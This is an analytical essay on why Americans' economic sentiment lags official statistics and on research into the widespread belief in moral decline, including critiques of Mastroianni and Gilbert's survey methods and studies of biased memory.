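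They attribute the difference to habit, arguing that a jump in prices is more upsetting after a long period of low inflation. A 23-year-old in 1979 had been 18 during the price spike of 1974 and had lived with high inflation ever since, whereas nobody under 43 in 2022 had been alive the last time inflation passed 7.5%. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, so it needs separate evidence.

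Morris's *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck* reports results from the political scientists Derek Epp and Christopher Wlezien on how sentiment responds to the same bad news at different times. The same large fall in the leading economic indicators, which tend to turn before the rest of the economy does, lowers sentiment by 13 points after good times and by 8 points after bad times. Their study covers economic conditions in general, so its results apply to prices only by analogy.

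Morris used that extension to build a new price variable. For each month, he extended the earlier trend in food, housing and vehicle prices, measured how far actual prices were above it, and divided the result by average inflation over the previous ten years. Prices 15% above trend count as 2.5 if average inflation was 6%, while prices 10% above trend count as 5 if it was 2%. He fitted the model without data from 1972–1983 or the recent years, then used it to predict each period.

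Morris concludes that the model works in both eras. Adding the rescaled price-level variable cut the typical error from 21.4 points to 8.7 in the 2020s, and it also improved predictions of the late 1990s in Morris's backward test. In the 1970s and early 1980s, it cut the error only from 9.7 to 9.6. The variable therefore did no harm in a period of high inflation, but it barely improved predictions there, where one might most expect it to help.

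Krugman also compares Joe Biden's presidency with Ronald Reagan's first term. The price level rose by almost the same amount in both, and in both inflation fell while prices kept climbing. Biden got no credit for the fall in inflation, but under Reagan consumer sentiment recovered strongly. In the University of Michigan's *Components of the Index of Consumer Sentiment*, the index of current conditions rose from 76.4 in 1980 to 104.9 in 1984, and the index of expectations rose from 56.8 to 92.7.

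The price-level account can explain this better than it may seem, because it compares prices with the path people were used to. Consumer prices rose by about 8% a year between 1973 and 1978. At that rate, the CPI would have reached about 103 in 1984, and it averaged 103.9. Prices were some 11% above that path in 1981 but had returned to it by the time Reagan sought re-election. Under Biden, people were used to 2% a year, and prices never returned to the 2% path. This explanation works only if Americans in 1979 expected 8% inflation to continue, which the price figures cannot show.

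Krugman's remaining objection is that the memory of old prices should fade, since few people remember what groceries cost in April 2021. The trend line that Bernstein and Posthumus use never adjusts, so on their measure the shock lasts until inflation has run below its old rate for years. Morris's second version adjusts with a delay because it leaves the latest five years out of the trend.

### The tone of the news

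News coverage of the economy has been more negative than the figures for output, unemployment, inflation and share prices would predict, according to research described in Good Authority's *The puzzle of Americans' economic pessimism isn't a puzzle at all*. If people base their view of the economy on the news, this could explain why they rate it lower than the statistics would suggest.

Morris's results are consistent with a limited effect of news tone on economic sentiment. A one-standard-deviation improvement in tone goes with a rise of 4.8 points in the Michigan index, or 3.2 points once the model also includes the share of people who blame higher prices. He reads the drop from 4.8 to 3.2 as evidence that gloomy economic coverage is often about prices. It could equally mean that the coverage makes people more likely to mention prices, and the regression can't distinguish the two explanations.

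In his follow-up, Morris removed from people's answers about prices whatever the tone of the news could predict. That was only 14% of the variation, and the remainder still predicted sentiment well. But the San Francisco index covers only newspapers, so the remainder can include the influence of television and social media, as Morris acknowledges. He also cites an October 2025 poll in which 41% of the people who follow politics least, and 25% of those who follow it most, named prices or inflation as the country's main problem. This is weak evidence against the idea that heavy news consumption creates the worry, because respondents could name only one problem and people who follow politics closely have more problems in mind.

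Gloomy coverage may also be reasonable. Three political scientists who studied coverage from 1980 to 2011 found that it follows leading indicators more closely than indicators of current conditions, according to Good Authority. Soroka and Wlezien (2024), in *People may be thinking that the US economy is poor*, add that many leading indicators were falling at the time, even as growth held up and inflation eased. Leading indicators are arguably the right comparison for the Michigan survey, since three of its five questions are about the future. The recession people expected did not come, but their forecast agreed with some of the official series.

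### Where the public may be right

Most Americans who are angry about prices and the statisticians who report that inflation has slowed can both be correct, because inflation measures how fast prices are rising, while people have the price level in mind. Morris estimates that prices in early 2026 were roughly 10% above where the old trend would have taken them. A person who says that things cost much more than they should is describing the price level accurately, and the official inflation figure is no evidence against that.

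People can be right about prices and still answer a question in the Michigan survey incorrectly. The first index question covers the past year, and Morris notes that by April 2026 wages had been outpacing prices for 18 months. Respondents whose pay had grown faster than their bills were wrong if they said prices had left them worse off than a year earlier. They may have been right about the past five years, like the residents of the invented town who were asked about burglary.

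Whether people are poorer than before the pandemic depends on what they buy. Bernstein and Posthumus compare incomes and hourly wages with particular prices:

- Hourly pay for ordinary workers grew much faster than grocery prices in the four years before the pandemic, when grocery inflation was about zero. Afterwards it was barely ahead.
- Household incomes grew at about their old rate between 2020 and 2024. They roughly kept up with overall prices, groceries and rent, and fell behind house prices and electricity.

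Typical households are right that their incomes no longer buy a little more each year, but the complaint that incomes buy much less than before is accurate mainly for people trying to buy a house.

besttrousers finds that the sentiment gap has generally been smallest for the poorest third of households. Before 2020 the richest third scored 95 on average and the poorest 78, a difference of 17 points that has since shrunk to 9. The blogger attributes this to large pay rises for low-paid workers after the pandemic, and to better-off households noticing higher prices for restaurants and childcare. That may explain the narrowing, but sentiment in all three income groups is far below what the old pattern predicts, so it can't be the main cause of the sentiment gap.

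### The same break in Europe

Consumer confidence has been low relative to spending in the euro area as well as the United States, which suggests that causes peculiar to America, such as its party politics or cable news, do not fully explain the gap. *The consumer confidence conundrum* (2026), by Piet Haines Christiansen, a strategist at Danske Bank, reverses the usual regression and uses consumer confidence to predict retail sales. A model fitted to data up to 2019 predicts that euro-area sales would be falling by about 1.5% a year in the spring of 2026, but they grew by 0.9%. For the United States, the model predicts growth of 0.8%, but sales grew by 5.6%.

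The American contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the standard US figure counts dollars spent and so rises when prices do. Still, households in both places were spending more than their stated mood would once have implied. In Europe the break came after the energy shock of 2022. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago finds that the link between sentiment and spending has also weakened in longer American data. Measured over ten-year periods, the correlation between the Conference Board's index and growth in real consumer spending averaged 0.60 before 2020. It fell below 0.25 in 2020 and has recovered only to about 0.35.

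These regressions are simple, and the bank's note to investors was not designed to find causes. *The Cost of Money is Part of the Cost of Living*, a working paper on borrowing costs by Bolhuis, Cramer and colleagues (2024), reports that sentiment gaps in other countries also track changes in interest rates, and that there is little support abroad for explanations specific to the United States. Prices and interest rates rose across the rich world at about the same time, so the international comparison favours an economic cause of some kind but doesn't help much in choosing between the two.

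### The fall since 2024

The recent fall in sentiment, from 79 in January 2024 to 44.8 in May 2026, is the hardest thing to explain. According to Morris, how far prices were above their old trend hardly changed over that period. That gap may help explain why sentiment was poor throughout, but it cannot explain a further drop of 34 points.

Particular events clearly contributed. besttrousers finds the largest gap in April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The record low came as the war with Iran pushed up petrol prices, and the share of consumers who mentioned that high prices were straining their finances rose from 50% in April to 57% in May, as Reuters reports. Krugman speculates that people also felt deceived, because Trump had promised in 2024 to bring grocery prices down, but none of the models tests this.

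Consumers' inflation expectations fell this autumn as the index rose. In October, when the preliminary reading was 46.3, consumers expected prices to rise by 4.7% over the next year, according to the University of Michigan's *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026). By early December they expected 3.5%, and the index was more than nine points higher. The improvement was in people's hopes for the economy, which also shifted along party lines after the November election. Their ratings of their own current finances fell slightly, which the survey's director, Joanne Hsu, attributed to the cost of living.

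## Seventy years of polls on moral decline

No statistical office counts how often people are kind or honest, so there is no official indicator for checking the belief that people have become less so. The psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert instead compared answers to survey questions about whether morality had changed with the answers people gave, over the years, to questions about the morality of their own time.

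### What Americans told pollsters from 1949 to 2019

For study 1, Mastroianni and Gilbert searched the databases of the main American pollsters for questions on whether other people's morality had changed. They found 177, which a total of 220,772 Americans answered between 1949 and 2019. On 149 of the questions (84%), a majority said morality had declined.

They kept questions about qualities that a wide range of Americans would call moral, such as kindness, honesty and respect. They left out questions about particular groups, such as evangelicals, and about customs whose moral importance has changed or is disputed, such as going to church or men holding doors for women.

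The share of respondents who reported moral decline did not change significantly over the 70 years. The estimated trend was a rise of 0.07 percentage points a year, with a margin of error from −0.11 to 0.24. Over the whole period, that range is equivalent to anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 17. In a second, Bayesian analysis, the data were about 25 times more likely if there was no trend than if there was one. A large change in how often Americans complain of moral decline is therefore unlikely, though these polls cannot rule out a modest one.

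When pollsters asked about specific groups, 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, 51% said the same of people with physical disabilities, and 50% of gay people. Mastroianni, replying to readers of his newsletter, Experimental History, infers that most people are not thinking of racism or sexism when they say that morality has declined. If so, respondents use "morality" in a narrower sense than the dictionary does, and nobody knows exactly what they leave out.

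Mastroianni and Gilbert found 58 questions put to 354,120 people in 59 countries outside the United States. On 86% of the questions, a majority saw moral decline. These questions date only from 1996 to 2007, so the claim that the belief has lasted for 70 years rests on American polls alone. The widest foreign evidence comes from Pew, which asked people in 40 countries in 2002 and 2006 how big a problem moral decline was. In every country a majority called it at least "moderately big". The question was flawed because it took the decline for granted, so a respondent who thought that people had always behaved badly would have had trouble saying so.

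### How steep a decline people see

The archived polls cannot show how large a decline people perceive, so Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans online in 2020 to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at various dates, on a scale from 1 to 7. In study 2a, 698 respondents, from a sample that matched the adult population on age, gender and race, gave an average rating of 4.91 to people in 2000, 4.76 to people in 2010 and 4.39 to people in 2020. The 2020 rating was still above the midpoint of 4. About 70% of the perceived fall came between 2010 and 2020.

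Study 2b asked 148 people about every second year from 2010 to 2020, and the ratings fell from 4.66 to 4.28. In study 2c, 347 respondents aged 18 to 69 gave people a rating of 5.20 for the year the respondent was born, 4.89 for the year the respondent turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. Older respondents reported a larger total fall only because they were describing more years, and the rate of decline per year was the same for young and old. Both liberals and conservatives saw decline in studies 2a and 2c, and conservatives saw more.

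Study 3 tested whether people were simply complaining about the young. Its 319 respondents rated people in general at 4.89 for 2005 and 4.35 for 2020. They also rated people aged 35 to 95 in 2020 as they were in that year and in 2005, and compared 20- to 35-year-olds in 2020 with people who were 80 to 95 in 2005. Each extra point of decline that a respondent saw in the same individuals was associated with an extra 0.50 points of overall decline. Each extra point by which a respondent rated the old of 2005 above the young of 2020 was associated with an extra 0.17. So respondents believe both that individuals have become worse and that worse people have replaced better ones. However, respondents gave all these ratings in one sitting, so part of the link may come from keeping their answers consistent.

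Other researchers have found the same pattern. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* replicated all four findings it tested from a later experiment in the same paper, which extended these ratings to the years before respondents were born. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in the United States and Britain how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good, and how well they live up to those values. Respondents saw a decline in both over the past century, with a larger decline in conduct.

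In that survey, one half of the sample gave average ratings of 5.49 for how much people valued kindness and honesty a century ago, 5.62 for 20 years ago and about 4.7 for today. They placed the whole decline within the past 20 years.

Yakura and colleagues then had half the participants talk with a chatbot trained only on text from before 1930 and try to predict its judgments on contested matters, such as a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. The other half did the same with a current model. After a session of about 22 minutes, the first group's rating for a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, which eliminated the perceived decline in values. The perceived decline barely changed in the second group. Participants may have learned from the old texts that people in 1930 disagreed with them about women and work, rather than how kindly people behaved. They could probably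 also guess what the experiment was about. Still, participants cannot have known much about the distant past if their impression of it changed this much in 22 minutes.

### Change questions against level questions

If people had been growing less kind each year, respondents in 2020 should have rated their own time lower than respondents in 2002 rated theirs. If the ratings stay level while most people in every sample report a decline, the two sets of answers cannot both be taken at face value. People may be wrong about the change, they may be judging the present by a standard that falls along with behaviour, or the two questions may be about different things.

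Gallup asks both kinds of question in the same interview. The table gives selected years from Gallup (2026).

| May of | Moral values "excellent" or "good" | Moral values "poor" | Moral values "getting worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 18% | 40% | 67% |
| 2008 | 15% | 44% | 81% |
| 2012 | 20% | 43% | 73% |
| 2016 | 18% | 43% | 73% |
| 2020 | 20% | 40% | 68% |
| 2023 | 11% | 54% | 83% |
| 2024 | 15% | 49% | 81% |
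| 2025 | 19% | 44% | 66% |
| 2026 | 12% | 56% | 80% |

In all 26 readings since 2002, at least 64% of Americans said that moral values were getting worse, and the average was 74%. Yet the share who rated moral values as poor was 40% in both May 2002 and May 2020. The answers were also inconsistent between 2023 and 2024, when the share saying "poor" fell by 5 points but 81% still said that values were getting worse. Mastroianni uses this pair of questions in his account of the research, published on Experimental History.

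One reader of the newsletter suggested that people asked whether morality is declining may instead answer whether it is bad, and Mastroianni agreed that people don't strongly distinguish the two. Consistent with this, the share telling Gallup that morality is "getting worse" tends to be high when the share saying "poor" is high, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the 26 readings. The crime polls had a similar problem, since people in counties with a lot of theft were more likely to say that crime had risen.

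The level series was flat before 2020 but has risen since. This year 56% of respondents rated moral values "poor", the highest share Gallup has recorded and 16 points above the figures for 2002 and 2020. If the earlier flat line counts as evidence against moral decline, the later rise should count as evidence for it, unless something else explains the rise. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* (2026) partly explains it. The share of Republicans saying "poor" fell from 73% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, then rose to 54% in 2026. Among Democrats it rose from 28% to 48% to 59% over the same years. The everyday conduct of neighbours and co-workers does not change that fast, so many respondents must be rating the country's politics. The series is therefore weak evidence about conduct, both before 2020 and since.

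In study 4, Mastroianni and Gilbert made the comparison on a much larger scale. They collected 107 questions about current morality that pollsters had asked at least twice between 1965 and 2020, to a total of 4,483,136 Americans. Some questions were about other people, such as whether they mostly try to be helpful or mostly look out for themselves. Others were about the respondent's own experience or behaviour, such as being treated with respect the day before. They fitted a straight line to the answers to each question over time. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variance in the answers. For 33 foreign samples with 7.4 million respondents, it explained less than 0.2%. They concluded that reports of current morality had been stable, and that the perception of decline was therefore very probably an illusion.

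### What 0.3% of the variance can hide

Soon after the paper came out, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long critique on Astral Codex Ten, *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* One of the oldest questions in study 4 is whether other people can be trusted. Alexander points out that the share of Americans who find others trustworthy has fallen from about 45% to about 30% in roughly 50 years, yet Mastroianni and Gilbert's method counts the change as negligible because the year explains only 0.8% of the variance in individual answers. Alexander was unsure whether he had understood the statistics, but the arithmetic supports his point.

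Code every "yes" as 1 and every "no" as 0. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and for yes/no answers it equals the share of yeses times the share of noes. If the yes share falls in a straight line from 45% to 30% over evenly spaced surveys of equal size, its average is 37.5%, so the total variance is

0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234

The part due to the year is the variance of the yearly shares themselves. For values spread evenly over a range, the variance is the square of the range divided by 12:

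0.15² / 12 = 0.0019

Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.8%, the figure Alexander found. The other 99.2% comes from people disagreeing within the same year. Those disagreements are always large, however much the country is changing, because everyone must answer yes or no.

The next table makes the same calculation for questions on which opinion starts above 50% and ends equally far below it.

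| Yes share at the start | Yes share at the end | Variance that the year explains |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.08% |
| 55% | 45% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.3% |
| 75% | 25% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% | 33% |

Even if a country went from unanimous trust to unanimous distrust, the year would explain only a third of the variance in answers. A 10-point change in public opinion would produce a figure of 0.3%, the upper limit Mastroianni and Gilbert report for their average. Few people would call a 10-point change in support for a political party negligible.

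How much variance the year explains also depends on whether researchers analyse individual answers or yearly averages. If they fitted the same line to the yearly shares of trusting people, the year would explain 100% of the variance, because the shares lie exactly on the line.

Mastroianni and Gilbert had a good reason not to rely on statistical significance, because with hundreds of thousands of respondents even a trivial change is significant. They also treated a trend as negligible if it lay within 0.1 standard deviations of zero, as all but one did. This second test has a similar weakness, because its strictness depends on the unit of time. If the limit applies to the change per calendar year, a yes/no share could fall by almost 5 percentage points every year and still count as negligible. If it applies to years rescaled by their own standard deviation, the limit corresponds to 1% of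 the variance, and a fall of about 17 points over the whole period would count as negligible. The drop in trust over the whole period is 0.31 standard deviations, three times the limit.

This does not show that the other level questions hide large changes. The share of variance explained is always positive, so it cannot distinguish rises from falls, but Experimental History describes the movements as small and in both directions. Many of the series are also short, and a very small share leaves less room for a hidden trend in a short series. For example, if a pollster asked a question in only two years, with equal samples, a 10-point change would explain 1% of the variance. The simplest remedy would be to report how many points each answer moved per decade.

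Mastroianni disputes how far trust itself has fallen. In a reply to readers on Experimental History, he says the earliest surveys were so noisy that the trend can look flat or steeply downward depending on the starting year. He estimates a fall of a few percentage points at most. In Nautilus' *Is Morality in Decline?* (2023), he said that answers to the trust questions "don't really change over time". A single odd year in the 1970s could distort a comparison between two dates, but it would not easily produce the steady fall of about 15 points that Alexander describes. Pew also concludes that Americans have come to trust each other less.

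Lower trust does not prove worse behaviour, however, because people's trust in strangers can fall either when strangers become less honest or when people hear more about dishonest ones. In the second case, the trust question has the same flaw as the change questions that the level series are supposed to check.

### Short series and a narrow idea of morality

Alexander also objects to the periods the polls cover. The polls of perceived decline go back to 1949, but he counted only one series of level questions that starts in the 1960s and three that start in the 1970s. Most of the level series cover roughly 2000 to 2015. People nostalgic for an earlier time are rarely thinking of 2000, and a slow decline might not show up in 15 years.

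The only series from the 1960s is a question, also used in Gallup's crime polls, about fear of walking alone near home at night. About 34% said yes then and about 37% in recent years, although the violent crime rate was about 2.5 times higher in the recent data. Alexander suggests that many people felt as safe as before because they had moved to the suburbs. He adds that the crime rate is itself a poor guide to morality, because the United States now imprisons three to four times as large a share of its people, and prisoners cannot offend on the streets.

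Crime has fallen further since he wrote, which weakens the comparison with the 1960s but not the point about fear. In Gallup's polls, fear was no lower in 2024 than in 1968, despite the steep fall in violence since the 1990s. Because fear has followed neither the rise nor the fall in violence, it can't be used to detect a change in conduct.

Even perfect data would not answer the objection that the surveys leave out much of what some people mean by "morality". Among the hundred or so level questions, Alexander found none on sex, marriage, child-rearing, drugs, patriotism, hard work or religion. He imagines someone born in 1940 whose parents taught that morality meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage and working hard. Between 1940 and 2020, by his figures, church membership fell from 75% to 50%, premarital sex rose from 20% to 75%, and the share of men of prime working age outside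 the labour force rose from 3% to 12%. By the standards of 1940, this person has seen a moral decline, whatever the trend in courtesy to strangers.

Mastroianni and Gilbert excluded these subjects because Americans disagree about them. Their claim is about what nearly everyone counts as good. Mastroianni told the University of Chicago in an interview that a more exact title would have been "The Illusion of Decline in Interpersonal Prosociality", which was too long for the journal. He also argues that ordinary people have this kind of decline in mind, since those asked for examples of moral decline most often mention a lack of respect or lying by leaders. A 2022 Gallup poll gives him some support. In *Record-High 50% of Americans Rate U.S. Moral Values as 'Poor'*, Brenan and Willcoxon report that the problem respondents named most often was "consideration of others".

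The most common answer can still come from a minority of respondents. The archived change questions also often mention "moral values" without defining them, so a churchgoer could truthfully answer that these are getting worse and mean that belief in God is declining. The archived questions in study 1 and the level questions in study 4 therefore don't quite measure the same thing. Studies 2a to 2c are a better match because participants rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were.

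### Specific acts and laboratory games

People's standards can drop without their noticing. Mastroianni and Gilbert give the example of people in Los Angeles calling traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022. They therefore put most weight on questions about specific acts. Pollsters have asked Americans whether, in the past year, they gave blood, volunteered, let a stranger go ahead of them in line, gave up a seat, carried a stranger's belongings, or gave food or money to a homeless person. Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that the meanings of "stranger" and "line" did not change between 2010 and 2020 in a way that could hide a loss of kindness. Answers stayed flat, as did the share of people who said they had been treated with respect the day before, which Mastroianni puts at about 90% every year.

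These are the best level questions in the archive. People probably exaggerate their own generosity, but if they do so by the same amount every year, the trend is still accurate.

Unchanged survey answers may not mean that conduct has stayed the same. One of the specific questions Mastroianni lists is whether anyone has stolen money or property from the respondent's household in the past 12 months. In Gallup's crime polls, the answers were the same in 2023 as in 2005, although recorded property crime had halved. If the police figures are right, the answers did not reflect a real improvement in conduct, and they presumably could fail to reflect a decline of similar size.

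The other defence relies on how people behave in experiments rather than on their accounts of themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by choosing selfishly, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both are selfish. A team led by Mingliang Yuan collected experiments with games of this kind from 1956 to 2017. They expected cooperation among American strangers to have fallen, but found that it had risen by about 10 percentage points.

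Mastroianni and Gilbert then explained the games to a new group of participants and offered a bonus to those who correctly estimated how cooperation had changed. On average, people guessed a fall of 10 points. This is the project's most direct evidence that people misjudge the trend, because the guess and the measurement cover the same behaviour over the same period. According to Mastroianni, people also slightly overestimated how much cooperation there was, so a low opinion of players in general cannot explain why they guessed a decline.

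The games also cover six decades, far longer than the period most of the level questions cover. But they are artificial, and Mastroianni calls them "pretty weird situations". A student who cooperates for a few dollars in a laboratory may be no more honest with a landlord than one who doesn't. The rise in cooperation is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of decency, but it is weak evidence about any particular kind of conduct outside the laboratory.

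### Which conclusions hold up

Most Americans believe that morality is declining, and have for as long as pollsters have asked. None of the objections undermines this finding, and it keeps appearing in new samples.

If morality had really fallen at a steady pace since 1949, a steady majority would have said so every year, but the same would happen if people always say morality is declining. The polls about change are therefore not evidence for or against a decline, and the evidence has to come from the level questions and the games.

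The conclusion that people's reports of current morality "have not declined over time" is too broad. It holds best for reports of specific acts and everyday treatment in the two decades or so up to 2020. It fails for trust in other people if that trust fell by anywhere near 15 points. Too few survey series cover the years before 2000 to judge that period.

For roughly 2000 to 2020, the case for an illusion is fairly good, and it answers part of Alexander's objection about dates. Respondents in study 2a reported a fall of 0.52 points on a seven-point scale over just those 20 years, not since the 1950s. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points, as is plausible for such a scale, that is a fall of 0.35 to 0.52 standard deviations. A series in which the year explains 0.3% of the variance has moved by only about 0.19 standard deviations, up or down. The typical level series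 is therefore consistent with some decline, but not one as steep as people reported.

The wider conclusion that people in every decade and country in the data were "almost certainly mistaken" goes beyond the evidence. Mastroianni and Gilbert describe their measures of the level of morality as "not definitive". They also cite the long historical fall in murder, slavery and conquest, which makes an unbroken moral decline over millennia very unlikely, but people could still have become less honest or neighbourly between, say, 1960 and 1990.

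Beauchamp (2026), in *Everyone thinks America is in moral decline. Everyone is wrong*, accepts that such surveys cannot prove that morals have not declined. As an example of real decline, he cites chattel slavery, which did not exist in the earliest North American colonies and made settlers more brutal and more racist once it was introduced. Abolitionists were therefore right to say that slavery had made America crueller. But because people report decline whether or not it is happening, Beauchamp puts the burden of proof on those who claim it and would presume stability when the evidence is mixed.

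The argument is right that constant reports of moral decline give no information about whether morals are declining now, but it doesn't follow that morals are stable. For everyday kindness since 2000, the questions about specific acts provide separate evidence of stability. For the three or four decades before that, the main evidence is a rise in cooperation in laboratory games, a disputed fall in trust and a question about walking alone at night.

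## Experiments on memory and changing standards

Since 1949, most Americans have told pollsters that morality is declining, whatever was happening at the time. A belief this constant needs a cause that operates in every decade, and Mastroianni and Gilbert propose one that they call biased exposure and memory. People pay more attention to bad information about others than to good, and the media supply plenty of it, so strangers always seem to be behaving badly now. The feelings attached to bad memories also fade faster than those attached to good ones, so strangers seem to have behaved better in the past. In Harvard Gazette's *moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023), Mastroianni gives the example of someone turned down for the school prom, who feels terrible at the time but may later find it funny. Someone who had a great prom probably still remembers it fondly.

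### How a steady world can seem to get worse

The following example is a simplification with invented numbers. Someone hears about ten things that other people did, four good and six bad. Each good act counts as +1 and each bad act as −1, so the present scores (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2. Years later, the good acts have kept 80% of their force in memory and the bad ones 50%. The same ten acts now score

(4 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.5) / 10 = +0.02

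Meanwhile, the person has heard about ten new acts, again four good and six bad, which score −0.2. People have behaved the same throughout, but the past looks better than the present by 0.22. The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures of good and bad acts.

| Acts heard about | Force kept in memory | Present | Remembered | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good, 6 bad | good 80%, bad 50% | −0.20 | +0.02 | decline of 0.22 |
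| 5 good, 5 bad | good 80%, bad 50% | 0.00 | +0.15 | decline of 0.15 |
| 7 good, 3 bad | good 80%, bad 50% | +0.40 | +0.41 | decline of 0.01 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | good 80%, bad 50% | +0.60 | +0.54 | improvement of 0.06 |
| 4 good, 6 bad | both 80% | −0.20 | −0.16 | decline of 0.04 |

With these rates of fading, the past looks better whenever more than two acts in seven are bad. People can therefore see a decline even when most of what they hear is good, mainly because good and bad fade at different rates. If they fade equally, as in the last row, the illusion nearly disappears.

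Mastroianni and Gilbert's supplement contains a full mathematical model, from which they derive two predictions. The perceived decline should shrink, vanish or reverse when people have heard mostly good things about the group they are rating, and also when they rate periods they remember little or nothing about, such as the years before their birth. The fourth row of the simplified example reproduces the first prediction. The example reproduces the second only partly. It implies that someone with no memories of 1940 or 1960 would rate the two years equally, since they have no faded events to make one look better than the other, but it does not give the score they would choose.

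The example also covers only one kind of biased memory. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite studies in which people were more likely to forget bad events altogether, or to remember them as good. If the person in the example forgot three of the six bad acts and remembered the other seven acts at full strength, those seven would average +0.14.

### Friends, and the years before birth

Study 5a tested the first prediction on 283 Americans recruited online. Using the same seven-point scale as in the earlier studies, they rated people in general for 2005 and 2020, and then did the same for the people they dealt with in daily life. Overall, their ratings of people in general were 0.36 points lower for 2020 than for 2005. The table splits this change into its two possible sources.

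| Change from 2005 to 2020 | People in general | People the respondent knew |
|---|---|---|
| In the same individuals | −0.15 | +0.23 |
| From the older people of 2005 to the younger people of 2020 | −0.44 | −0.23 |

Respondents thought that the individuals they had known for 15 years had become better people. They still rated their younger acquaintances below the older ones they used to know, but the difference was smaller than for the population as a whole.

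The improvement among acquaintances fits the mechanism but has other possible causes. People tend to stay in touch with those who treat them well and lose touch with the rest, so those they still know after 15 years are a favourable sample. Mastroianni and Gilbert also assumed, but did not measure, that people hear mostly good things about their friends and relatives. Their prediction that the decline will be "attenuated, eliminated or reversed" is easy to satisfy, since only a decline at least as steep would contradict it.

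Some of these results depend on excluding more than 200 of the 500 participants, who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent ages. With their answers included, neither the overall decline nor the decline in the same individuals was statistically significant for people in general. The improvement among acquaintances remained significant.

Study 5b asked 387 people to rate five dates: the current year (2021), the year they turned 20, the year they were born, and 20 and 40 years before their birth. In 2024 Clearer Thinking repeated the study with 533 people and registered its analysis in advance.

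| Period | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 20 years before birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| From 20 years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| From birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| From age 20 to the present | −0.68 | −0.73 |

*Replication of “The Illusion of Moral Decline” by Mastroianni & Gilbert* (Anderson, 2025) repeated the earlier study 2c with 86 people. Only the changes within respondents' own lifetimes were significant in either study. In the replication, the perceived fall from birth to the present was 1.08 points, but the fall from birth to age 20, at 0.28, was not significant. Most of the perceived fall came after age 20, and the fall before that age is small enough to go undetected in a modest sample.

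People, including older people, see a decline since they turned 20 and even over the previous four years. Mastroianni therefore rejects, on Experimental History, the explanation that people mistake their own growing up for a change in society because adults were kind to them as children.

The mechanism does not explain why respondents rated the years before their birth so highly. In the original study, they rated two periods before their birth between 5.05 and 5.14, compared with 4.27 for 2021. They had no memories of either period, so they must have based those ratings on something else, perhaps their earliest impressions.

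Mastroianni and Gilbert say the two studies make their mechanism a viable candidate but do not show that it caused the illusion, which they expect to have several causes. Clearer Thinking gives the same warning about its own replication. A test of the cause would have to change what people heard or how well they remembered it, and neither study did this.

### How quickly bad feelings fade

The memory part of the mechanism rests on much older research. Psychologists had studied the faster fading of bad feelings for decades before it was named the fading affect bias in 2003. *A Fading Affect Bias First* describes diary studies in which people recalled more pleasant events than unpleasant ones, and the feelings attached to unpleasant events faded faster. According to *Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias*, the difference in fading appears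 within 12 hours of an event, stays constant for three months and then grows. Researchers have found the bias in various cultures. A bias that grows with time would make people report more decline over longer periods, as they do.

Most studies of the fading affect bias ask people to recall how an event felt when it happened and to say how it feels now, then subtract one answer from the other. Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, also asked people directly how their feelings had changed. They found the bias there too, but those answers also rely on memory. Diaries are better evidence because people record the feeling at the time.

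The bias is an average, and individual memories vary. Hoehne and Zimprich distinguish feelings that fade from those that stay fixed, grow stronger or turn into their opposite. The bias also varies between people. Walker, Yancu and Skowronski (2014), in *Trait anxiety reduces affective fading for both positive and negative autobiographical memories*, found a weaker bias in more anxious people across three studies, one of which used diaries. Marsh, Hammond and Crawford (2019), in *Thinking about negative life events as a mediator*, found no link with anxiety among 296 people, but those with more symptoms of depression kept more of their bad feelings, partly because they thought about bad events more often.

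If biased memory causes the perceived decline, depressed people should see less of it, because their bad memories tend to fade less. In the table of invented numbers, raising the weight that bad acts keep in memory from 50% to 80% cuts the perceived decline from 0.22 to 0.04. None of Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies tested this, and the results of such a test would be hard to interpret, because depressed people may also notice more bad behaviour in the present.

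People are also unlikely to correct for the bias, because they expect the opposite. In the studies in *Time heals all wounds?*, participants expected bad feelings to outlast good ones and not to fade at all in the first week.

People also remember experiences as better than they were. Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal adjustments in the evaluation of events*, asked people about a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week bicycle tour of California before, during and after each. In all three studies people expected to enjoy the event more than they did, and within days they remembered it as better than it had been. The researchers called this pattern the "rosy view".

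The rosy view fits what people say about their own lives better than what they say about their country. It makes both the past and the future look better than the present, but most Americans think their country's best years are behind it.

A related claim is that good results from the past feel more recent than bad ones, especially to people with high self-esteem. FORRT's *It feels like yesterday* records a replication with more than 3,000 participants as "mixed". People who thought about their best grade felt slightly closer to it, but self-esteem made no reliable difference and accounted for about 0.1% of the variance. The replication tested how distant a memory feels, so it neither supports nor refutes the rosy view.

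People also remember overall impressions better than sequences. In *A test of the peak-end rule with extended autobiographical events* (Kemp, Burt and Furneaux, 2008), 49 students sent a text message each day of a holiday to say how happy they had been. Afterwards they could not recall how their happiness had changed from day to day. If people can't remember how their own happiness changed over a single week, they are unlikely to answer a question about 20 years of other people's conduct by recalling how it changed over that time.

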